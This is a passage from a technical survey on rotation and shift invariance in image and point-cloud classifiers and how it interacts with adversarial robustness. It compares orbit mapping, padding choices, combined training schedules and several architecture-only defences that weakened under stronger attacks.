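Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Training or Architecture?*, removed the 30-degree limit and tested every whole-degree rotation. Their method, orbit mapping, picks one standard version of an image from its orbit, the set of all its rotated versions, and gives only that version to an ordinary network. It finds the average direction in which brightness increases along two circles around the centre, then rotates the image until that direction points up. Rotating the image beforehand also rotates this direction, so the method still produces the same picture.

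The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 with bilinear interpolation. The two rows with pooling come from the 2022 paper.

| Method | Clean | Average over rotations | Worst rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.98% | 40.06% | 1.31% |
| Random rotations in training | 85.54% | 75.99% | 44.71% |
| Training on the worst of ten rotations | 69.32% | 68.54% | 50.21% |
| Pooling over four quarter turns | 93.56% | 66.46% | 20.22% |
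| Orbit mapping | 87.99% | 84.12% | 68.60% |
| Orbit mapping and random rotations | 85.40% | 81.82% | 71.09% |
| Orbit mapping, pooling and random rotations | 90.47% | 87.92% | 80.07% |

A picture that the network classifies correctly at 324 of 360 angles counts as 0.9 of a correct answer in the average column and as zero in the worst-case column. The method with the higher average can therefore be the more vulnerable one. Training on the worst of ten rotations gives an average accuracy 7.5 points lower than training on random rotations, but a worst-case accuracy 5.5 points higher. Adding random rotations to orbit mapping also lowers average accuracy and raises worst-case accuracy.

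With random rotations alone, 55.3% of images fail at some angle and the average error is 24.0%, so an image that fails at any angle fails at about 43% of them on average. Adding orbit mapping reduces the share of images that fail at some angle to 28.9%, but those images fail at about 63% of angles on average. An exactly invariant network would fail on each image at every angle or at none. Orbit mapping brings the network closer to this, so the attacker has fewer images on which the choice of angle matters.

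Orbit mapping would be exact for continuous images, but a grid of 32 × 32 pixels makes the estimated direction unstable. When CIFAR-10 images were rotated, the standard deviation of the corrected orientation was less than 10 degrees for about 78% of them and larger for the rest. Accuracy also depends on the interpolation method. Without random rotations, the worst-case accuracy of orbit mapping was 74.49% with bicubic interpolation and 34.57% with nearest-pixel copying. An attacker who could choose the method would use nearest-pixel copying, so the 68.60% in the table overstates accuracy against such an attacker.

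Orbit mapping also lowers clean accuracy by six points on CIFAR-10, where an image's orientation helps to classify it. Photographs of skin lesions have no natural upright direction, and on these the method lowered clean accuracy by only 0.5 points while raising worst-case accuracy from 82.52% to 87.96%.

Shifman and Weiss apply a similar idea to shifts. They score every possible crop of an image with a fixed function and classify only the highest-scoring one, which usually stays the same when the camera moves a little. Applied to DINOv2 without retraining, this method reduced the share of images whose predicted class could change under a one-pixel shift from 6.6% to 1.3%, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

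Learned and built-in symmetry still perform differently in recent networks. In *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026), an ordinary VMamba trained with rotations through the full circle scored between 85.00% and 86.50% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet when tested at the four quarter turns. The equivariant version scored between 88.44% and 88.58%. It improved accuracy more than consistency across angles, and four fixed angles are a mild test.

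### Point clouds

A three-dimensional point cloud is a list of coordinates, so rotating it doesn't require the interpolation that a pixel grid does, and orbit mapping can be exact. Gandikota and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to align each cloud with the directions in which its points spread out most, then passed it to the classifier PointNet.

| Method | Clean | Average over rotations | Worst rotation |
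|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.15% | 10.37% | 0.09% |
| Random rotations in training | 72.13% | 72.39% | 35.91% |
| PCA alignment | 74.12% | 74.12% | 74.12% |

Random rotations give nearly the same average accuracy as alignment but less than half its worst-case accuracy. Alignment stops the attack completely, but it lowers the network's accuracy by 12 points on objects in their usual position.

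Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, compared ten point-cloud networks, including three rotation-invariant and two equivariant ones. They rotated test objects about four kinds of axis in 10-degree steps, giving 144 settings. Each equivariant network's score was the same at every setting, 87.3% for one and 84.3% for the other. RIConv++, the best invariant network, scored between 90.7% and 94.7%. Of the five ordinary networks retrained with much wider rotations, PointMLP came closest to RIConv++, trailing it by 3.7 points on average and by at most 6.7. Each setting turned every object by the same angle, so an attacker who chose a separate angle for each object could lower the ordinary networks' scores further.

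The invariant networks were among the most sensitive to random noise on four of the five datasets. They describe each point relative to local axes computed from its neighbours, and noise disturbs those axes. On ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects, strong noise reduced the similarity between the internal representations of the noisy and original point clouds by 0.45 to 0.54 for the three invariant networks, and by 0.11 to 0.26 for four of the five ordinary ones. PCA alignment also increased sensitivity to noise. Rotation invariance therefore seems to increase sensitivity to another kind of change, though the experiment used random noise rather than an optimised attack.

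Part of that disadvantage comes from training. Chowdhury and colleagues retrained all ten networks on rotated, noisy and partly hidden objects, with a penalty much like Yang and colleagues'. RIConv++ gained at least 45 points of accuracy under noise and kept its invariance to rotation. After retraining, it tied with PointMLP at 82.3% on a separate benchmark of 15 corruptions.

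## What happens to pixel attacks when a network is made more invariant

Making a network more stable under shifts and rotations, whether through its structure or through training on transformed images, can make it easier to fool with small pixel changes. The clearest evidence about structure comes from very small networks, though on some data more stability makes the network harder to fool. In larger networks, the experiments mostly show that training on transformed images reduces robustness to pixel changes. Training against both pixel changes and transformations can avoid much of that loss.

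### Varying only the padding

Singla and colleagues tested whether their theorem about shift invariance matters for real images by varying only the padding in a simple network. They trained networks on MNIST digits, which are 28 × 28 pixels, with one convolutional layer of 1,000 filters of the same size. Without padding, each filter fits the image in only one position, so the network is an ordinary fully connected one with 1,000 hidden units. Circular padding wraps the image around at its edges and gives each filter more positions. With about 28 pixels of padding, each filter is applied at every position, and averaging its responses makes the network almost fully shift-invariant. Changing the padding doesn't change the number of weights in the filters.

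Consistency is the share of cases in which a network keeps its label when the image shifts by a random amount.

| Padding (pixels) | 0 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 18.06% | 15.13% | 29.83% | 38.40% | 71.45% | 97.80% |

The more consistent networks were less robust to PGD attacks in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Singla and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where fully connected networks had similar clean accuracy to shift-invariant convolutional networks but withstood attacks better, especially at large ε.

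Only the padding changes, so this is good evidence that the structure caused the loss of robustness. But the networks have a single convolutional layer, and the attack was ten steps of PGD from one random start, which is a weak check for gradient masking. The test digits are also centred, so robustness was measured at only one position. A network that keeps the same label for only 18% of digits when they are shifted is useless at most other positions, much like the ordinary classifier in the dot example.

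A larger experiment on padding supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with four ways of filling the border. The table gives averages over ten runs with 3 × 3 filters. The normally trained networks faced a weaker attack than the adversarially trained ones, so the two AutoAttack columns are not comparable.

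| Padding | Normal training, clean | Normal training, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 90.26% | 8.52% | 71.84% | 36.88% |
| Mirrored pixels | 90.15% | 5.79% | 73.11% | 36.82% |
| Repeated edge pixels | 90.13% | 4.90% | 70.79% | 35.91% |
| Circular | 90.10% | 4.69% | 69.17% | 32.09% |

After normal training, all three alternatives do worse than zero padding, so the disadvantage is not unique to circular padding. After adversarial training, only circular padding does clearly worse. In theory, circular padding makes a convolution exactly shift-equivariant, which would fit the results of Singla and colleagues. However, Gavrikov and Keuper cite earlier work in which zero padding increased shift invariance and circular padding appeared to break it, so we can't be certain which of these networks was the most shift-invariant.

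In their experiments, enlarging the filters from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 raised the normally trained, zero-padded network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 8.52% to 39.18%. After adversarial training, the same change added only 0.6 points. Comparisons of normally trained networks may therefore overstate how much an architectural change helps after adversarial training. Singla and colleagues did not use adversarial training, so the effect of shift invariance might shrink in the same way.

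### Data on which the effect reverses

Singla and colleagues then looked for the cause using artificial signals of 2,000 values each. In one dataset, each class consists of random signals at right angles to one another. In the other, the signals are sine and cosine waves, and the class depends on whether the wave completes an odd or even number of cycles. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the change an attacker needed.

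| Signals and network | 50 signals per class | 100 signals per class | 200 signals per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random signals, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

With 50 random signals per class, the change needed to fool the shift-invariant convolutional network is less than a third as large as the change needed to fool the fully connected network. On waves, it is about twice as large.

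The two datasets differ in what a shift does to them. Shifting a random signal produces an almost unrelated signal, and the shifts of a single one can fill all 2,000 dimensions. A shift-invariant network has to keep all these copies on the correct side of its boundary. A shifted wave, by contrast, is only a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency:

sin(2πk(x + s)) = cos(2πks) sin(2πkx) + sin(2πks) cos(2πkx).

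All shifts of a wave with frequency k lie in the same two-dimensional space, and shifting never changes k, which determines the class. The linear theorem cannot explain the convolutional network's success here, because the waves average to zero and a linear shift-invariant classifier could not separate the classes.

Extra dimensions may reduce robustness only when they also bring the classes closer together. To separate the two effects, Singla and colleagues gave all random signals in a class the same component of size p, which guarantees a margin between the classes. Without that component, going from 50 to 200 signals per class lowered the fully connected network's average distance from 0.106 to 0.060. With p = 0.3, it fell only from 0.181 to 0.170, although the number of dimensions grew just as much. The margin predicted robustness better than the dimension did. Singla and colleagues call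 this answer tentative and tested it only on the fully connected network, where they could control the margin.

On this account, shift invariance reduces robustness when shifted copies of one class come close to the other class, and can increase it when the classes differ in a feature that shifts preserve. Photographs contain both kinds of feature, so results on the artificial data cannot show whether invariance will raise or lower robustness on photographs.

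### Why rankings of large networks are weaker evidence

Singla and colleagues also ranked ready-made ImageNet classifiers. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, was the most robust to PGD and had a consistency of 78.11%, while the other convolutional networks all exceeded 85%. Two vision transformers, with consistencies of 83.51% and 78.06%, were more robust than two Big Transfer ResNets with 87.23% and 88.31%. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet and a fully connected network had consistencies of about 35% and 29%, compared with more than 75% for the ResNets. AlexNet and the fully connected network had lower clean accuracy than the ResNets, but their accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew stronger.

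The correlation fits the theory, but these networks differ in depth, filter size, normalisation and training as well as in shift invariance. Gavrikov and Keuper's results show how much filter size alone can matter in normally trained networks. The advantage of transformers is especially doubtful evidence, since Bai and colleagues' matched networks were equally robust after adversarial training. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical basis for comparing the shift invariance of such networks.

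*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) suggests that adversarial robustness and shift invariance affect a network's internal representations differently. It measured how sharply the path of a network's representations bends as the input changes from one image to the next. In a ResNet-50, adversarial training straightened the path strongly, while added shift invariance straightened it only slightly. In AlexNet, however, shift invariance appeared to straighten the output. This is indirect evidence at best, because curvature does not directly measure robust accuracy.

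### Training on larger rotations

Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks and their group-equivariant counterparts on images randomly rotated by up to θ degrees, and raised θ in steps from 0 to 180. As θ grew, both kinds of network kept the same predictions under larger rotations but became less robust to PGD. When an ordinary network had trained on the full range of rotations, an attack at only 2/255 changed more than half of its CIFAR-10 predictions.

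For an ordinary network on MNIST, Kamath and colleagues also report that the estimated average distance to the decision boundary fell from about 5 to below 4 as θ rose from 0 to 180, while accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3 fell from around 65% to 20%. An accuracy of 65% is suspiciously high for a network without adversarial training, since even Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack fooled such a network on most digits. The PGD attack may have been weak, or ε may refer to rescaled pixel values, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

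Each of these series holds the architecture fixed and varies the training data. The results therefore show that learning rotations reduces robustness to pixel attacks, even in networks with equivariant structure. They do not establish that the structure causes the reduction. Testing that would require comparing the two architectures with the same training and the same clean accuracy.

Some of the loss of robustness may also occur because the task is harder. Training on all rotations lowered an ordinary network's accuracy on upright CIFAR-10 images from 92.89% to 85.00%. Kamath and colleagues partly allowed for this by counting changed predictions instead of errors. But a network that has to recognise every object at every angle may still have smaller margins between its classes, much as training on all shifts reduced the margin in the linear dot example.

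In the reverse experiment, Kamath and colleagues adversarially trained networks with growing ε. The networks became more robust to pixel changes, but their predictions changed more often under random rotations and shifts. Training with TRADES gave the same pattern. Accuracy on rotated images fell much less than these changes in predictions suggest. Adversarial training at 8/255 lowered accuracy under random rotations only from 33.99% to 33.07% for one CIFAR-10 network and from 35.35% to 33.50% for another. The evidence that training for invariance reduces pixel robustness is therefore clearer than the evidence that adversarial training reduces invariance.

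### Combining the two kinds of training

Kamath and colleagues tried to ease the trade-off by increasing both the range of rotations and the size of the pixel changes used in training each time the learning rate dropped. The table shows results for VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The PGD attack has a radius of 8/255. The last column measures average-case robustness, since it uses random rotations through the full circle.

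| Training | PGD | Clean | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations only | 0.00% | 85.00% | 83.78% |
| PGD only | 44.88% | 80.08% | 33.07% |
| PGD, then rotations | 0.00% | 85.46% | 83.99% |
| Rotations, then PGD | 45.80% | 81.03% | 33.19% |
| Both from the start | 32.79% | 54.60% | 53.69% |
| Rotations, then both | 35.94% | 60.27% | 59.02% |
| Gradual schedule | 36.01% | 64.96% | 61.41% |
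| Rotations, then gradual schedule | 37.16% | 66.58% | 63.04% |

When one kind of training follows the other, the network loses what it learned first. Training on both at once avoids this but lowers all three scores. The best schedule in the table scores 4.4 points higher under PGD and 9.4 points higher under rotations than training on both from the start.

Part of that gain comes from first training on rotations alone. Among the networks that started this way, the gradual schedule adds 1.2 points under PGD and 4.0 under rotations. For a ResNet-18, it lost 0.1 points under PGD and gained 3.1 under rotations. The schedule therefore reduces the trade-off, but the VGG16 still scores 7.7 points lower under PGD than after PGD training alone. A stronger attack would probably not change that order, since raising PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowered the scores of the networks in the second and fifth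 rows by less than two points.

The conflict is much smaller when the attacker can use only limited rotations and shifts. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) adapted TRADES to several attacks. The spatial attack searched 300 combinations of angle and shift for the most damaging one, and the pixel attack was a stronger, adaptive version of AutoAttack. The combined attack applied the most damaging rotation and shift first, then altered the pixels.

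| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Pixel attack | Rotation and shift | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.68% | 0.00% | 25.94% | 0.00% |
| Pixel changes only | 84.92% | 53.01% | 18.51% | 3.52% |
| Rotations and shifts only | 94.91% | 0.00% | 81.98% | 0.00% |
| The worse of the two for each image | 84.72% | 50.66% | 77.39% | 14.25% |
| Alternating among all three attacks | 83.65% | 49.45% | 76.01% | 35.33% |

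Compared with training on pixel changes alone, alternating training loses 3.6 points under pixel attack and gains 57.5 under rotation and shift. Most of the apparent conflict between the two kinds of robustness disappears once the network trains on both. These results probably differ from Kamath and colleagues' because of the range of rotations. A slightly tilted car still looks like an upright one, but rotating images through a full circle removes orientation as a clue.

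The combined attack lowers even the best network in the table to 35.33% accuracy. The true worst case may be lower, because the rotation that does the most damage on its own may not be the best starting point for a pixel attack. Rowe and colleagues also prove that, on a version of Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data, no linear classifier can beat random guessing against a combined attack, though the theorem does not cover deep networks. The attacker can reverse the many weak coordinates and then move the one strong coordinate to a position where the classifier gives it little weight.

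The type of spatial attack matters too. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, compared networks trained against increasingly strong PGD attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs. As pixel robustness rose, accuracy under rotation and shift tended to fall, but accuracy under local warping rose steadily. Sun and colleagues suggest that PGD training makes a network rely on an object's overall shape, which local warping mostly preserves. They used gradients to search for rotations, a method that worked poorly for Engstrom and colleagues, so the warping results are more convincing.

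### Ignoring changes that matter

A network can also fail by keeping its answer when the correct answer changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such an input an invariance-based adversarial example. For instance, altering 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 while the network still labels it 3. An ordinary robustness test would count this as a success because it treats the original label as correct for every change within ε.

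To make such images automatically, the researchers searched for the training digit of another class that was closest to a test digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then altered the test digit to look more like it, within the attack's limits. They also edited 50 digits by hand. To check whether the meaning had changed, they had 40 people each classify 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of its labellers agreed on a label other than the original. People judged the unaltered digits reliably, agreeing unanimously on 98 of 100.

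The automatic method succeeded for 55 of 100 digits when it could change a few pixels by any amount, for 21 when no pixel could change by more than 0.3 of the full range, and for 37 when that limit was 0.4. Editing digits by hand succeeded 88% of the time at the 0.4 limit. The next table shows how often three networks agreed with the new human label on the successful automatic examples.

| Network | Few pixels changed | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
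|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The undefended network matches human judgement best in every column. The middle column has only 21 images, so each one counts for almost five points, but the large gaps in the other two columns support the same conclusion. In further tests, training against larger pixel changes made networks worse at detecting changes in meaning. Even networks trained with ε below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

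A certificate does not prevent this error, because a correct proof that the label will stay the same can also cover changes that make the label wrong. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST for any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On their 100 automatically generated examples at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, its agreement with people fell to 12%.

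These limits are very large: 0.4 is about 13 times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. But the problem can also arise at ordinary limits. Bartoldson and colleagues judged some altered CIFAR-10 images invalid at 8/255.

The excessive invariance in these experiments came from training. Tramèr and colleagues trace it to overly robust patterns in the data, the opposite of the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well and survives changes of 0.4, but it does not make a digit an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training brought the networks closer to human judgement, though those trained with large ε still did worse than the undefended network. Teaching a network invariances that fit the task can therefore reduce its excessive invariance.

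Later work found the same kind of error outside vision. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) trained networks to keep their answers under irrelevant changes to a graph, then tested them on 1,000 pairs of graphs with different correct answers. Depending on the model and training run, the ordinarily trained network responded to the difference on 179 to 354 pairs where the invariance-trained one did not, while the reverse happened on only 6 to 16. A simpler test that edited only the original part of each graph would have missed this loss of sensitivity.

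Adversarial training does not make all of a network's invariances less sensible. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for images that changed a ResNet-50's internal representation as much as possible while one chosen output kept responding. On average, the images found for adversarially trained versions were easier to interpret than those for a standard network. This is compatible with the MNIST results, which concern the final label under changes of limited size.

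The errors also seem to be fairly specific to each network. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes images that are changed substantially without changing the label a network gives them. It cites earlier tests on ImageNet in which such images transferred between architectures much less well than ordinary adversarial images.

### Pooling that keeps the order of responses

Pooling, an architectural choice, can also cause excessive invariance. Suppose an equivariant layer applies a filter at four orientations and gets responses of 3, 2, 1, 0 for one image and 3, 0, 1, 2 for another. No quarter turn converts one sequence into the other, yet they have the same maximum, sum and average. A network that pools in any of these ways cannot use this filter to tell the images apart.

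Sanborn and Miolane (2023), in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, replace the maximum with the triple correlation. For quarter turns it is

T(a, b) = Σ_g Θ(g) Θ(g + a) Θ(g + b),

where Θ(g) is the response at orientation g, and a and b are numbers of quarter turns. Take a = 0 and b = 1. The first sequence gives 3·3·2 + 2·2·1 + 1·1·0 + 0·0·3 = 22, and the second gives 3·3·0 + 0·0·1 + 1·1·2 + 2·2·3 = 14. Rotating an image only changes the order in which the products are added, so T stays the same. Calculated for every a and b, the triple correlation is a complete invariant. Two sets of responses give the same values only if one is a rotated version of the other, apart from rare cases in which a Fourier coefficient is exactly zero.

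Sanborn and Miolane took 100 MNIST digits as targets and adjusted random images until the network's representation of them, just before the classifier, matched that of a target. Every image turned into the target or a rotated copy of it when the network used the triple correlation, but with max pooling they found images unrelated to the target for all 100 digits. The triple correlation also raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 points on four tasks, in networks with similar numbers of parameters.

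The test shows that max pooling discards information the task may need, and that a different layer can keep it. But the search placed no limit on the size of the change, so it was not a pixel attack. Completeness prevents two different images from sharing a representation, but it does not limit how quickly the representation changes as the image changes. Because the layer multiplies three responses, raising each by 1% raises its output by about 3%. The classifier that follows can also discard information, since it has to give many different images the same label.

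The number of values the triple correlation produces grows with the square of the number of transformations. *bispectrum* (Mathe, Mataigne and colleagues, 2026) provides a shorter complete invariant based on Fourier coefficients, which needs 172 values instead of 576 for the 24 rotations of a cube. Its clean accuracy matched that of other pooling methods on tissue images and was 5.0 points higher than that of max pooling on three-dimensional organ scans.

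Max pooling often works well in practice despite the information it loses. One reason, according to *The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion* (2024), is that each additional filter multiplies the number of classes that the pooled values can separate. Images with the same pooled value under one filter can have different values under another. With only two filters, the complete invariants still kept accuracy above 85%.

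## Claims that architecture alone protects against pixel attacks

Adversarial training is slow, lowers accuracy on unaltered images and protects best against the attack used in training. A network whose structure resisted pixel attacks after ordinary training would avoid these drawbacks, and researchers have claimed several times to have built one. The newest claim is for rotation-equivariant networks, which have not yet been tested against a strong attack. Strong attacks on two earlier designs showed that they were much less robust than claimed.

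### An equivariant network that rivals adversarial training

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that rotation- and scale-equivariant layers make networks robust to pixel attacks without adversarial training. Their best-documented network is equivariant to quarter turns in all ten layers and has no scale-equivariant layers. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. The first row comes from the slides for Wang and colleagues' conference talk.

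| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ten layers | 11.0% | – | – | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Rotation-equivariant, ten layers | 64.96% | 58.87% | 52.37% | 37.80% | 12.46% |
| Plain, adversarially trained | 67.0% | 60.4% | 54.0% | 42.1% | – |

At ε = 0.03, slightly below the usual 8/255, the equivariant network is only 1.6 points behind the adversarially trained one. Under FGSM at the same radius, it leads by 67.1% to 66.1%. The gain also appears on CIFAR-100, in a network that runs an ordinary, a rotation-equivariant and a scale-equivariant layer in parallel and joins their outputs. That network kept 29.6% accuracy at ε = 0.01, compared with 2.5% for a plain one. Results varied by less than one point between training runs.

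A score of 52.37% would be exceptionally high. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained scored 45.8% under PGD at 8/255, and normally trained networks usually score close to zero under the same attack.

### What the theorems cover

Under the first theorem of Wang and colleagues, the gradient has the same size throughout an orbit, but the sine classifier showed that this size can be large. Their second theorem splits a small change to the image into a part along the orbit and a part at right angles to it, and states that the gradient varies far more in response to the second part. In the proof, Wang and colleagues grant that away from the orbit "the equivariant structure offers no constraint" on this variation. Pixel attacks operate away from the orbit, because the orbit under quarter turns is four separate images and no small change runs along it. Even if the network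 were equivariant to rotation by any angle, only one direction out of 3,072 would run along the orbit of a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem therefore gives no protection against pixel attacks.

Wang and colleagues also argue that equivariance improves CLEVER, an estimate of an input's distance to the decision boundary. CLEVER divides the margin by the largest gradient found near the input, so masked gradients would inflate the estimate and the same objection applies. The paper reports no CLEVER scores for the trained networks.

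Scale equivariance needs a separate argument because resizing an image changes its length as a vector, so the first theorem does not apply. Wang and colleagues suggest that combining several image sizes smooths the gradient, but they do not derive a bound on the gradient's magnitude.

### Doubts raised by the experiments

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, the fully equivariant network scored 64.96%, and the side-by-side design, which is only partly equivariant, scored 64.82%. The ordinary branch of the side-by-side design breaks the rotation symmetry of the whole network, so if symmetry were the source of the robustness, the fully equivariant network should have scored clearly higher.

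How the branches were joined mattered much more. When Wang and colleagues summed the three branches' outputs with learned weights instead of stacking them, accuracy under PGD fell almost to zero at the larger radii. The same happened when they placed the equivariant and ordinary layers one after another. All these networks contain the same kinds of equivariant layer, so something other than symmetry must account for much of the difference.

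The results on corrupted images are also hard to reconcile with the headline figure. Wang and colleagues attacked images from CIFAR-10C, which adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test set. The table gives average accuracy over 19 corruptions.

| Network | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.28% | 1.34% | 0.38% |
| Ordinary and rotation-equivariant branches | 13.59% | 3.28% | 0.81% |
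| Ordinary, rotation- and scale-equivariant branches | 2.95% | 0.05% | 0.00% |

The three-branch design, which did well on clean images, does worse than the plain network here. The two-branch design does best, but its accuracy is still below 1% at ε = 0.03. Part of the drop must come from the corruptions themselves, and the paper does not give the type of attack, the depth of these networks or their accuracy without an attack. Still, a network with a wide margin around most images should not lose nearly all its robustness when the brightness changes, but the three-branch network kept only 8.4%.

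The attack may have been weak. Wang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack and do not state the number of PGD steps. Their adversarially trained network scored 54.0%, which is high for a plain convolutional network and suggests a mild attack. The units of ε could explain this. Many programs standardise pixel values before training, and if the attack worked on standardised values, ε = 0.03 would change the original pixels by only about 2/255.

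An older result supports the same conclusion. In 2018, Dumont and colleagues ran standard pixel attacks on networks with the same kind of group convolution, and the attacks completely fooled nearly all of them. No other group seems to have published a re-test of the 2025 networks, although the code is public.

### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

The two older claims show how such results can change under a stronger attack. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first compared 30 convolutional networks. Those that better predicted the responses of neurons in a macaque's primary visual cortex were also more accurate under weak attacks (r = 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks).

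They then replaced the first layers of ordinary networks with a model of this brain area. The model's filters detect stripes of particular widths and orientations. Their weights are based on measurements from animals and stay fixed during training. The model also adds random noise to each response, with a variance that grows with the response, as in real neurons. The table gives ImageNet results for ResNet-50.

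| Network | Clean | Under attack | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Visual-cortex front end | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

The front end nearly matches adversarial training under attack and loses much less accuracy on clean images. But the attacks were tiny, changing each pixel by between a quarter of a brightness step and one full step in the ℓ∞ norm, compared with the usual CIFAR-10 limit of eight.

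Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 points, so the fixed filters and their nonlinearities alone provided about four of the 34.7 points gained. But adding noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of the total improvement. Dapello and colleagues accounted for the noise by averaging ten gradients at each PGD step, and they confirmed that larger changes eventually reduced accuracy to zero, so the gain at these small radii may well be real.

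The benefit of the biological front end shrinks at the standard attack radius of 8/255. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) put the same front end on a small three-layer network and attacked it at this radius on CIFAR-10. They also tested their own front end, which replaces the biological filters with a scattering transform, a fixed mathematical decomposition of the image into patterns of different sizes and orientations.

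| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-cortex front end | 58.66% | 18.07% | 9.47% | 27.57% |
| Visual-cortex front end without noise | 64.42% | 1.51% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| Scattering transform with noise | 46.12% | 26.16% | 24.84% | 39.88% |
| Scattering transform without noise | 76.44% | 6.03% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Adversarially trained | 58.07% | 33.94% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

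The comparison puts the front end at some disadvantage, because Dapello and colleagues designed it for larger images and networks. But the adversarially trained network here has three times the front end's accuracy under PGD and almost the same clean accuracy.

AutoAttack alone would have given the opposite ranking. It is stronger than PGD against the adversarially trained network, as expected, but it leaves both noisy networks 15 to 18 points more accurate than PGD does. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) explains that AutoAttack was meant for networks without randomness. Its random mode, which Su and Kempe used, runs only two versions of PGD and averages 20 gradients per step. The scattering network's 24.84% accuracy is therefore best read as an upper limit, because a longer attack with more averaging might lower it further.

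Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, tested another idea from biology. They added noise to images and blurred them away from a chosen point, as human peripheral vision does. Their networks were up to 15 points more accurate under attack than networks with the visual-cortex front end, but adversarial training still did better.

### A multi-resolution ensemble

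Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made the boldest of the three claims in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Their network receives four copies of an image, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, each with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast. Many of the network's intermediate layers have their own separate classifiers. After an attack on the final layer, the classifiers at most earlier layers still identify the original object, so combining their predictions should make the network harder to fool.

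CrossMax replaces a simple average of the layers' scores, in which one layer with a large error could outweigh the others. Suppose two layers give "cat" and "dog" scores of (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the attacked layer gives (0, 9). The averages are 1 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, which leaves (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−9, 0). It then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class, which changes nothing here, and takes the median for each class. "Cat" wins by 0 to −1.

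Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that three such networks combined, without adversarial training, reached 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 result was above the best on RobustBench. Light adversarial training raised the results to 78.1% and 51.3%. They also found that attacks on the network produced recognisable features of the target class, and proposed that a network will be robust if its adversarial changes make sense to people.

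In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained single networks with the published code and attacked 100 test images. Each attack in rows four to six of the table builds on the one above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
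| Images made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two adapted attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

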